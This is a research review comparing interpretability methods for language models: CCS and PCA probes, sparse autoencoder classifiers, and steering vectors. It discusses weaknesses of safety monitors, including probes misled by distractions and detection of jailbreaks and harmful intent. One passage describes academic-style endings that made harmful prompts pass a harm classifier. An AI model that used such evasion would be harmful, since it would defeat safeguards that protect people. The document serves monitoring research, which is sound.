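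The eigenvalue method also returns further directions, ranked by how much contrast they contain, which can reveal a badly constructed dataset. On COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, no method did much better than guessing. The top direction separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones, because the two answers often differed in sentiment as well as plausibility. The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly above the best CCS seed. Correcting for variance does not help distinguish truth from sentiment when both change within the same pair, so someone still has to look at the examples to decide which direction represents truth and which represents sentiment.

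### Salient distractions and unbalanced data

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods under conditions closer to those where someone might need them. They compared CCS and PCA with a random probe as the floor and a probe trained on the correct labels as the ceiling. They also tested few-shot prompting methods and a probe trained on labelled easy statements in the hope that it would carry over to harder ones. If anything, the design favoured CCS, because they chose the layer where CCS did best on unmodified data.

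One set of tests used school mathematics problems from GSM8K, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers gave one of the two solutions a conspicuous feature: agreement from a character in the prompt, additional punctuation, or a different tense. They chose the solution at random, so the feature did not correlate with correctness. The most salient features reduced accuracy most, and the character's agreement reduced it more than punctuation or tense did. This extends the result with Alice's opinion from film reviews to mathematics, and from 2022-era models to Llama 3.1.

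The distraction occurs naturally in LIAR, a collection of political statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement is labeled for accuracy and for political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. Most methods did well when the prompt was about political leaning, but most still sorted the statements by politics when the prompt was about accuracy. A weighted combination of several principal components avoided this error, which fits the finding that truth can appear in the second or fourth component. The same technique did not work on a dataset of online comments.

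Without accuracy labels, a user of such a probe would see clean clusters and confident answers and might never learn that they were about politics. The blog version of the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), warns of failures that go unnoticed because the methods are most useful where nobody can check their answers.

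Canavan and colleagues also varied the proportion of correct solutions in the GSM8K training data from 0% to 100%. The balance matters because it sets the variance of s in the simple model of the activations. If a fraction q of the solutions is correct, that variance is 4q(1 − q), which is 1 when half are correct, about 0.04 when 99% are, and zero when all are. When all are correct, every text ending in "Yes" is true, so subtracting their average activation removes truth along with the word. Well before the proportion reaches 100%, almost any other property that varies between the questions will have more variance than truth.

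Security monitoring data is often unbalanced in this way, because most of what a monitor sees is harmless. Canavan and colleagues tested the methods on sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. The unsupervised methods, which don't use the correct labels, did poorly even when half the training examples were malicious, and often did worse when nearly all were safe. The poor results with balanced data were partly due to the methods picking up features such as the length of the answer. None of the unsupervised methods was reliable across the tests with distractions, unbalanced data, and a mix of mathematics and political opinions.

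## Do sparse autoencoders detect concepts better than logistic regression?

CCS and PCA look for a single direction in a single dataset, and the direction they find often tracks the wrong property. SAEs learn their dictionaries from general text, and a researcher can then use labelled examples to pick the latents that match a property. If latents correspond to the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on a few of them should need fewer examples than one built on raw activations and pick up fewer accidental patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks and found that adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary classifiers did not improve results on average.

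### Building a probe from latents

Each of the 113 datasets labels texts with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, a place is in Manhattan, a tweet is happy, or an athlete plays basketball. The texts run from 5 to 1,024 tokens. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for it. All probes used the activation at the last token of layer 20, the layer where the ordinary classifiers did best. That choice may slightly favour the ordinary classifiers, because a few latents might represent a concept cleanly at some other layer. A probe on raw activations can also combine many weak traces of a concept, which a probe on a few latents can't do.

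To choose latents for a task, Kantamneni and colleagues compare each latent's average strength in the two classes. For latent i, with strength zᵢ, they compute

dᵢ = | average of zᵢ over positive examples − average of zᵢ over negative examples |

and keep the k latents with the largest values. They then train a logistic regression on those k strengths, with an L1 penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. The selection step is therefore a difference of means, applied to one latent at a time.

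Like a difference of means, it also ignores how much a latent varies within each class. A latent that averages 9.0 on positives and 6.5 on negatives outranks one that averages 2.1 and 0.1, even if the first varies so widely that it separates the classes badly. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) raise this problem in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* and note that correcting for scale helps when k is below 32 but makes little difference above that.

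Kantamneni and colleagues used six SAE probes, combining k = 16 and k = 128 with SAEs of about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. They had found that a larger k and more latents active at once both helped, while the total number of latents hardly mattered. They chose these settings partly on test scores, and this small leak of test data favours the SAEs.

The five baselines all use the raw activations:

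- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- PCA regression with up to 100 components
- nearest neighbours, which goes by the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which adds up the votes of many small decision trees
- a neural network with one to three small hidden layers

Each baseline had ten settings to choose from, and validation data decided among them. Logistic regression was most often the best of the five.

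### The quiver of arrows

Someone who already has five classifiers wants to know whether a sixth kind is worth adding. Kantamneni and colleagues call their test of this the "quiver of arrows", and it has four steps:

1. Train the five baselines and measure each one's AUC on validation data.
2. Pick the baseline with the highest validation AUC and record its AUC on the test data.
3. Add the SAE probes, pick the best method again by validation AUC, and record its test AUC.
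4. Subtract the test AUC in step 2 from the one in step 3.

Adding SAE probes to a set of baselines can lower the test AUC a practitioner ends up with, because the practitioner has to choose a method before seeing the test scores. Suppose logistic regression has the best validation AUC of the baselines, 0.90, and a test AUC of 0.89, while an SAE probe has a validation AUC of 0.91 and a test AUC of 0.87. The practitioner picks the SAE probe for its higher validation AUC and loses 0.02 in test AUC compared with choosing from the baselines alone. If the SAE probe's validation AUC had been 0.85, the practitioner would have picked logistic regression anyway and lost nothing.

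With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The two choices were identical on the other 99 tasks, so the whole decrease comes from those 14, where the SAE probes scored higher on validation data but, on average, lower on test data.

The test could put SAEs at a disadvantage, as the paper acknowledges, because the six additional candidates have six chances to win on validation data by luck. But SAE probes still did worse when the best of them was compared directly with the best baseline on the test data. A replication on Llama-3.1-8B, with a single SAE of 128,000 latents, also found no significant advantage for SAEs, although the SAE's lead on a few datasets was larger than any on Gemma.

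### Conditions that should have favoured SAEs

With plentiful, balanced data, a logistic regression has enough examples to find a good direction by itself, and the SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activation. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more under four harder conditions.

The first was scarce data. With ten examples and thousands of dimensions, many directions separate the classes perfectly, and most of them are wrong. Restricting the choice to directions that already represent concepts should rule out most of the wrong ones. Class imbalance creates a similar shortage in one class, even when the whole dataset is large.

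When some training labels are wrong (label noise), a probe with thousands of weights can fit the errors, whereas a probe on 16 latents is less able to. Finally, the inputs may change between training and use, for instance from English to French. A dense probe might rely on an incidental feature of the English examples, but a latent for the concept itself should still activate on the French ones.

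| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 examples | Quiver | Slight average loss |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positives | Quiver | No average gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Worse on average |
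| Shifted inputs | Eight altered test sets | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the quiver relies on validation data that resembles the test data. Flipped labels also corrupt the validation set, and results on an English validation set don't show how well a method will work on French text.

The procedure did select SAE probes on up to 40 datasets in some of these conditions. In the smallest samples, this was partly an artefact, because several methods had perfect validation scores and the procedure broke ties in favour of the SAE.

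SAE probes are meant to reduce overfitting when data is scarce, but researchers must first use the same scarce labels to choose the latents. Using ten examples to pick 16 latents out of 131,000 will turn up some that differ between the classes only by chance, so the SAE probe is prone to overfitting too.

For monitoring AI systems, a shortage of examples in one class may matter more than a shortage in both. A developer watching for rare misbehaviour would have perhaps three examples of it and thousands of ordinary cases, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues either reduced both classes together or kept at least 5% of examples in the smaller one. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes with one to ten positive examples and either 1,750 ordinary emails, for detecting spam, or 340 honest answers, for detecting dishonesty. Compared with using equal numbers of each class, the extra negatives raised AUC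 by 0.045 and 0.055. Those gains are averages over the five best probe designs, so we can't tell from them whether SAE probes benefit more than others.

### The "living room" latent

The clearest example of an SAE probe failing came from the tests on shifted inputs. One of the 113 tasks is to detect whether a text contains the phrase "living room". A single latent, which an automatic labelling system described as responding to mentions of living rooms or parlours, has an AUC of 0.99 on this task in English but 0.64 on French translations of the same texts.

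Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and measured how strongly the latent activated on each. It activated most strongly on the English and not on the French. The latent's description fit the English examples it was based on but was too broad, since the latent detects something closer to an English phrase than to a kind of room.

They also tested whether the SAE probes were failing because they used irrelevant latents alongside good ones. For three tasks, they took the top eight latents, had OpenAI's o1 model rank their descriptions by relevance, and dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUC on shifted inputs by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for a question-answering task, but it didn't help on the third task, which asks whether a historical figure was a politician. Even where pruning helped, it recovered only a small part of the AUC lost to the shift.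 The descriptions were also an unreliable guide to which latents would work. In the "living room" task, the latent o1 ranked last was described as being about laboratory equipment, but it had the highest AUC of the eight on the French texts, at 0.648.

### Pooling over a whole text

All of these probes use only the last token's activation, which may not retain information about a single dangerous sentence in the middle of a long message. The most encouraging earlier result for SAEs came from a study that used every token.

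In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a preliminary 2024 report from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They max-pooled both the latents and the raw activations, taking the maximum value of each latent or activation coordinate over all the tokens in a prompt. On prompts written by a language model, the pooled latents did as well as the pooled activations or slightly better, but on prompts written by people, raw activations at the last token did better.

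The largest difference appeared when they translated the prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded them in base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. The latent-based classifier had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the activation-based one. This is the opposite of the "living room" result. The SAE here was trained on a lot of extra biology text, which may have helped. With one altered dataset in the Anthropic study and eight in the other, it's hard to tell which outcome is typical.

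Max-pooling suits latents much better than raw coordinates, so applying it to both still favors the latents. It works when each number already represents something, and the coordinates of a raw activation usually don't. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and a concept is present when the first exceeds the second. A positive text has tokens with activations (3, 0) and (3, 3), and a negative text has tokens with (3, 3) and (0, 0). Taking the maximum of each coordinate gives (3, 3) for both texts, which makes them indistinguishable. A latent that computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂) has a maximum of 3 on the positive text and 0 on the negative one, so it still separates them after pooling.

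A fairer baseline lets the probe learn where to look. Kantamneni and colleagues used a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which language models weigh tokens against each other:

score = Σₜ aₜ (v·hₜ),  aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

Here hₜ is the activation at token t. The learned vector q determines the weight aₜ that each token gets, and the learned vector v serves as an ordinary probe direction. In the two-coordinate example, setting both vectors to a multiple of (1, −1) makes the probe put most of its weight on the first token of the positive text. Bricken and colleagues had themselves suggested that this kind of pooling might help both latents and raw activations.

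Kantamneni and colleagues then ran the comparison on a random sample of 60 datasets with k = 128:

| SAE probe | Baseline | Datasets the SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled, chosen on validation data | Last token or attention-pooled, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent gain in the second row came from giving the SAE probes the whole text and the baselines only its last token. The SAE probes still win about four times as often in the third row as in the first, so pooling seems to help them a little more than it helps the baselines. But the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, and the difference of three datasets between the first and third rows could easily be chance. No number of wins out of 60 gives 2.2%, so the comparison may cover only part of the sample.

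### Studies that found an advantage

In the same month as Kantamneni and colleagues' paper, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reported that SAE features did beat ordinary probes. Both groups used Gemma 2 models and Gemma Scope, but Gallifant, Chen and colleagues built their classifier differently. They summed each latent's activation over all tokens and set the result to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise. They then trained a logistic regression on these values for every latent in the dictionary instead of a selected few.

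Their tasks included detecting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), harmful requests and toxic text in several languages. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are positive with the share of positive texts that get flagged. On toxicity, the full set of latents scored 0.85 to 0.90 across different amounts of training data, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for raw activations and 0.75 to 0.80 for latents chosen by mean difference. But when they averaged over many pairs of training and test languages, the selected latents had a higher mean score and varied less than the full set.

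This study summed SAE features over all tokens but used only the last token for its raw-activation baseline, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out in their reply. They also converted their own max-pooled latents to zeros and ones with the same threshold, which made the probes worse. Unlike the original method, that check did not sum the latents or use the full dictionary, so it isn't a replication.

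Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that both groups pooled their latents. Pooling alone therefore can't explain why they disagree. Settling the disagreement would require both sides to use the same model, data, choice of latents and classifier. The missing experiment would test Gallifant and colleagues' features against an attention-pooled probe on their own datasets.

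A second favourable study came from OpenAI. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) used GPT-4o activations and an SAE with 512,000 latents to train probes for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Probes on max-pooled latents generally beat probes on the last token's raw activations, except on sentiment with little training data, apparently because the last token already holds most of the sentiment information and the other tokens add noise. Raw activations did worse when max-pooled, as the two-coordinate example would suggest. In two of four tests with altered inputs, the SAE probes carried over less well than the last-token probes.

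Tillman and Mossing did not test attention pooling, but they found another way to gather a text's information in one place. They appended a question to the text, such as whether it contains violence, and trained an ordinary linear probe on the last activation after the question. This did about as well as the SAE with plenty of data, and usually did better with little data. Appending a question adds computation for every text, whereas most of an SAE's computation is done in advance. Their results support SAE probes over a plain last-token probe when the monitor doesn't have enough compute to run the model again, but they don't show that an SAE is the best way to use the other tokens.

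Kantamneni and colleagues do not reject SAEs as a whole, and they treat probing as a proxy for general usefulness. They accept that SAE probes might eventually beat their baselines with more work, provided the baselines get equal effort. They also allow that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might improve probing only a little. If that is right, a tie in probing is weak evidence about whether SAEs find real concepts, though it is still good evidence about which probe to use.

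### Finding flaws in a dataset

The case for SAEs is stronger for inspection, because people can examine latents one by one. Bricken and colleagues noticed that their classifier relied on a latent for academic formatting instructions, such as requests for 2,000 words with italic headings, which were associated with harmless prompts in the training data. They wrote three endings in that style and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both classifiers, including the one that did not use latents, then classified nearly all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. Endings they derived from individual coordinates of the raw activations worked far less well.

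Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT text. One latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. To look for the flaw without an SAE, they ran the ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and listed the highest-scoring tokens, which were mostly punctuation. This method uses the probe's whole direction, so it is a stronger baseline than the single coordinates in the Anthropic study.

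Logistic regression is limited because a single probe direction shows its dominant pattern, while separate sparse autoencoder latents can show several at once. Public tools also make latents quick to look up. On one grammar dataset, a latent outperformed logistic regression on the mislabelled examples.

### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts with SAEs. The team had trained the Gemma Scope SAEs and had reason to want them to succeed. They expected SAEs to do worse than linear probes on familiar data, since a linear probe learns directly from labels. But they thought a probe on a few SAE latents would do better than a linear probe on unfamiliar data, because it would have less capacity to learn accidental patterns.

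The researchers trained probes on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts, using layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. They disguised some of the harmful prompts with jailbreaks and made others harmless by asking only for something like a word count of the dangerous text. The 3,850 prompts in the unfamiliar test set came from other sources and used different jailbreaks and different harmless instructions.

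The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. No single latent came close to fitting the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it well but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what was predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half the gap. Max-pooling helped little, possibly because the model already collects the relevant information at the marker that ends the user's message.

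The baseline was so close to perfect that this task could never have shown an SAE advantage, but it could show that SAEs lose something. In one experiment, the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. For the original SAEs, this reduced AUC by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar set. Some of the information that carries over to new jailbreaks is therefore in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and no choice of latents can recover it.

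Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the rest of the gap and think more than one may apply. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary wouldn't help. The SAE might have learned the relevant concepts poorly or missed some of them. It might also have latents for accidental patterns that are just as clean as those for real ones, so using few latents wouldn't keep a probe from relying on accidental patterns. Before the comparison, they had used latents to discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and had removed that pattern. Removing it presumably helped the linear probe too, so the final scores understate what the SAEs contributed.

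The team decided to make basic research on SAEs a lower priority for now. They said the probing results alone would not have justified this decision, but other groups had found similar failures when using SAEs to remove knowledge from models and to steer them. They argued that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat good baselines. They suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but expected them to remain useful for investigating unexplained model behaviour. They said they might return to the subject if its main problems proved solvable.

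### Newer dictionaries

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Their 113 tasks have since become a standard benchmark. In *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026), Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow introduce a design that uses the same direction to detect a latent and to reconstruct the activation from it, after a learned transformation of the space. They report that it beats both earlier SAEs and raw activations on the probing tasks of SAEBench, a test suite for SAEs. On those 113 tasks, it improved only marginally on earlier SAEs, and at one layer an older design did better.

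They write that improved SAEs, including their own, have answered the objections of Kantamneni and colleagues. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because it limits every probe to between 1 and 32 inputs, which for raw activations are single coordinates. A logistic regression normally uses all the coordinates, and its strength comes from combining them. The result shows that a few latents are more informative than a few raw coordinates, which is useful for anyone who needs a short explanation of a classifier's decision. It doesn't show whether the new SAE beats a logistic regression on all the coordinates.

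The results are closer to a tie when the probe is unrestricted. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), logistic regressions on SAE latents and on raw activations both scored 92.21 on SAEBench's text classification tasks. A slower method, which works out the latent strengths separately for each input instead of using a trained encoder, scored 92.38. Its 0.17 lead is about the size of the uncertainty in the raw-activation score (0.16).

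Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped for tests on systems whose true features are known, unlike those of a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides one by generating artificial activations from a known set of features. The best SAE design detected these features with an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression probes, trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.974. Like a linear classifier, an SAE latent takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and applies a threshold. An SAE encoder could therefore in principle have used the same directions as the probes, but training without labels did not find them.

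## Do learned features steer a model better than a difference of means?

Steering tests whether a direction that detects a concept also influences what the model writes. The researcher adds the direction to the model's activations while it runs and reads the output. If adding a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge makes the model mention the bridge in an answer about cooking, the direction affects its behaviour. Steering could also be used to control a model without changing its prompt or weights.

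### The steering formula

Most steering methods use the same formula:

h′ = h + αw

Here h is the activation at one layer, w is a direction, usually of unit length, and α is the strength. The model continues its computation from h′ instead of h, typically at every token. The output hardly changes if α is too small, and becomes repetitive or stops making sense if α is too large. The methods differ mainly in where they get w. It can be the difference of means between texts with and without the concept, the column of the dictionary D for one SAE latent, the top principal component of activations from texts with the concept, or the weights of a linear probe. A trained vector comes from adjusting w until the steered model gives a high probability to example texts with the concept.

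### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these directions with prompting and finetuning on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers of each. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from a public list of descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent meant to represent it. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included the concept, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses to other instructions. The methods that need training examples used these responses.

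To test steering, they gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and let it write up to 128 tokens at each of 14 strengths. Five instructions served to choose the strength and the other five to measure the result. A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for whether it included the concept (C), addressed the instruction (I) and was fluent (F). The score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

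A response rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. If any of the three ratings is 0, the whole score is 0, so a fluent and helpful answer that leaves out the concept scores 0.

The detection test used the directions as classifiers on new texts. Some of the negative texts were deliberately hard because they used a word related to the concept, but in a different sense. The table gives averages over the four layers.

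| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to activations) | 0.741 | – |
| Full finetuning (2B model only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA (finetuning through small added matrices) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (vector trained for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent, chosen by description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
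| SAE latent, chosen by AUC on the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| PCA on differences between random pairs | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| PCA on texts with the concept | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Vector trained for steering only | 0.026 | 0.912 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | – | 0.914 |
| Integrated gradients | – | 0.426 |
| Input × gradients | – | 0.246 |

Prompting steered best, using a prompt that a language model wrote to ask for the concept and that was placed before the instruction in Gemma's input. Finetuning was second. The difference of means was well behind both but ahead of the SAE latents and PCA. Its lead over the SAE was modest. It won on 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half a win, and at the later layer of the 9B model it scored 0.158 to the SAE's 0.140.

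The steering table doesn't include scores for unsteered models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports them for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 50 AxBench concepts. They scored 0.164, 0.159 and 0.169, presumably because some concepts turn up in ordinary answers. The table uses a different sample of concepts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the average SAE latent did about as well as no steering. PCA and the linear probe may have done worse than no steering. The difference of means clearly beat the unsteered scores only at the earlier layer of each model in the table, where it scored 0.297 and 0.322.

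Wu and colleagues found no significant difference in detection between the difference of means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1. The SAE latents chosen by description did much worse, and they still trailed when only about 1% of the texts were positive, a condition that should suit a sparse method. A logistic regression on word counts, which uses no activations, scored 0.914, only 0.028 below the difference of means, so most of what the detection test measures is available from the words alone. Wu and colleagues attribute the word-count model's high score to regularities in machine-written text.

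### Why a good detector can steer badly

The linear probe came second on detection and nearly last on steering. The Gaussian example from the first section may explain why. The class means there differ by (2, 0), so adding the difference of means to an example at the negative mean moves it exactly to the positive mean. Adding (2, −1.6), which points in the LDA direction, moves it equally far along the first coordinate but leaves it 1.6 below the positive mean on the second. That puts it at a Mahalanobis distance of 2.67, farther out than about 97% of the positive class. The LDA direction helps a classifier because it cancels noise, but steering along it moves the activation to a region where the model's activations rarely fall.

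Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, draw a similar distinction within an SAE. The encoder's weights detect a latent and may include corrections for noise, so the decoder's direction is the more natural one to add when steering. Wu and colleagues used the encoder for detection and the decoder for steering. The automatic descriptions had often pointed to the wrong latent for detection, and picking the latent with the best AUC instead raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but left steering slightly worse.

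### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that researchers had been choosing the wrong latents. They distinguish input features, which respond to certain tokens in the text, from output features, which make the model produce certain tokens. To tell them apart, they multiply a latent's direction by the model's output matrix to list the tokens that the direction promotes. They then amplify the latent while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the best-ranked of those tokens becomes. This increase is the latent's output score, which can be computed without examples of the concept.

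One latent in Gemma-2 responded strongly to the word "primary" but had an output score close to zero. Amplifying it heavily made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying another latent, with an output score of 0.81, produced coherent sentences about hair. Few latents scored highly as both input and output features. Input features were common in early layers and output features in late ones, so a description based on the texts that activate a latent can be accurate and still useless for steering.

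On AxBench's concepts for the 9B model, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 gave these results:

| Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with selected latents | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.322 | 0.158 |
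| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but at layer 31, three quarters of the increase appeared in the rerun before any selection. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the higher rerun scores. They compared the new SAE scores with the old difference-of-means scores, which might also have risen in a rerun. Selection also removed concepts from the SAE average, while the difference-of-means average still included the concepts on which that method failed. The experiment is good evidence that output scores identify the latents that steer well, but it doesn't establish that those latents beat a difference of means on the same concepts.

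Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They matched latents to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches on each site after filtering by output score. On several sites, the latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, though less well than prompting. The output score contributed little, so better labels alone may help a lot. But prompting also scored higher than in AxBench, perhaps because tags such as "baseball" are simpler than AxBench's concepts. Like Arad and colleagues, they did not rerun the difference of means.

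Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether more interpretable SAEs also steer better, using 90 SAEs on three models. They measured interpretability by whether a language model could describe a latent and then predict which new texts would activate it, and measured steering with AxBench's score. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, so for two SAEs picked at random, the more interpretable one steered better about 65% of the time. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs and disappeared among those with many active latents.

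They then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Steering scores were on average 53% higher than with latents selected by output score, but this figure may be inflated because they kept the best of several groups of latents for each SAE. Among the selected latents, the correlation between steering scores and interpretability fell to about zero. A readable description is therefore weak evidence that a latent will steer the model. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) adds that the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour are often not the best for steering it, and that others pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe work comparably well.

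*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) compared a sparse method with contrastive activation addition, a form of the difference of means. The task was to steer answers toward six levels of a scheme for classifying learning goals, and optimising sparse latents scored highest on five. On the level "understand", it scored 0.950, against 0.907 for the same optimisation without sparse latents and 0.752 for contrastive activation addition. Nearly four fifths of the gain over contrastive activation addition on that level therefore came from the optimisation, and the rest came from using sparse latents.

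### Steering the language of an answer

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) provides a direct comparison on a different task, making a model answer in a chosen language. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score is the harmonic mean of two percentages: how often the output is in the target language, and how relevant a language model judges it to be. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Method | Score |
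|---|---|
| Difference of means | 84.5 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.1 |
| Prompting, instruction in English | 67.7 |
| Prompting, instruction in the target language | 67.3 |
| Linear probe | 48.6 |
| Difference of means on SAE latents | 42.3 |
| LDA | 23.6 |
| PCA | 15.1 |

LDA and the probe again did badly at steering, although the probes identified the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onward. The difference of means also used more data than LDA, ten million tokens per language compared with 100,000.

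Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the 42.2-point gap between the raw and SAE versions can't be attributed to the SAE alone. The raw version steered at layer 20 and the SAE version at layer 25, and public SAEs existed for only five layers. The SAE version's steering strength is also unclear, because the text gives 15 as the best value while the list of final settings gives 5.

The algebra limits the conclusion further. Let z̄₁ and z̄₀ be the average latent strengths for the target and source languages. Since the decoder is linear, the direction that the SAE version adds is

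D(z̄₁ − z̄₀) = (average reconstruction for target) − (average reconstruction for source)

The SAE version is therefore also a difference of means, taken over reconstructions instead of activations. It uses every latent, so it doesn't benefit from picking out a clean one. The result is evidence against passing a difference of means through an SAE. It is weaker evidence about steering with a single well-chosen latent, which another group had reported could switch the output language with up to 90% success.

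The lead over prompting did not hold on a second model, the multilingual Aya-Expanse-8B, where the two prompts scored 90.2 and 88.9 and the difference of means scored 83.1. No public SAE existed for that model.

### Which method leads now

Several newer methods have outperformed prompting on AxBench. They train the intervention instead of computing a direction from the activations. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained a vector on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *HyperSteer* (2025) introduced a second network that takes a description of the concept and generates a steering vector for it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, observed that a prompt changes some tokens' activations strongly and others barely. Their method, A-PSR, imitates this by learning a separate strength for each token at every layer.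 FLAS, the method in *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), uses a network to move the activation along a path that depends on the concept.

| Steering score at layer 20 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latent | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Single vector, trained on preferences | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Single vector, trained to imitate prompting | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
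| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |

FLAS scores highest of these, and it also beat prompting on concepts left out of its training, by 0.25 on the smaller model and 0.02 on the larger. The two single vectors are a closer comparison for the difference of means because they use the same formula, h + αw, and on the 9B model they score nearly three times as high. Adding one fixed direction can therefore steer quite well, and the difference of means does poorly on AxBench mostly because of the direction it finds.

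Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, report still higher scores, 1.51 and 1.52 on the two Gemma models, but on a different scale. Their scores correspond to averaging each rating over all responses before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose two responses have concept ratings of 0 and 2 and full marks on the other ratings. AxBench scores them 0 and 2, for an average of 1, while averaging the ratings first gives 1.5. MetaSteer did beat prompting when Jafari and colleagues scored both methods by averaging the ratings first, by 1.51 to 1.05 and 1.52 to 1.24.

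In reruns, the prompting baseline has scored nearly as well as it did originally. For example, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports 1.079 on the 9B model. LoRA, the finetuning baseline, scored about 0.64 on the 2B model in the original comparison, but *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914, which is higher than A-PSR's score.

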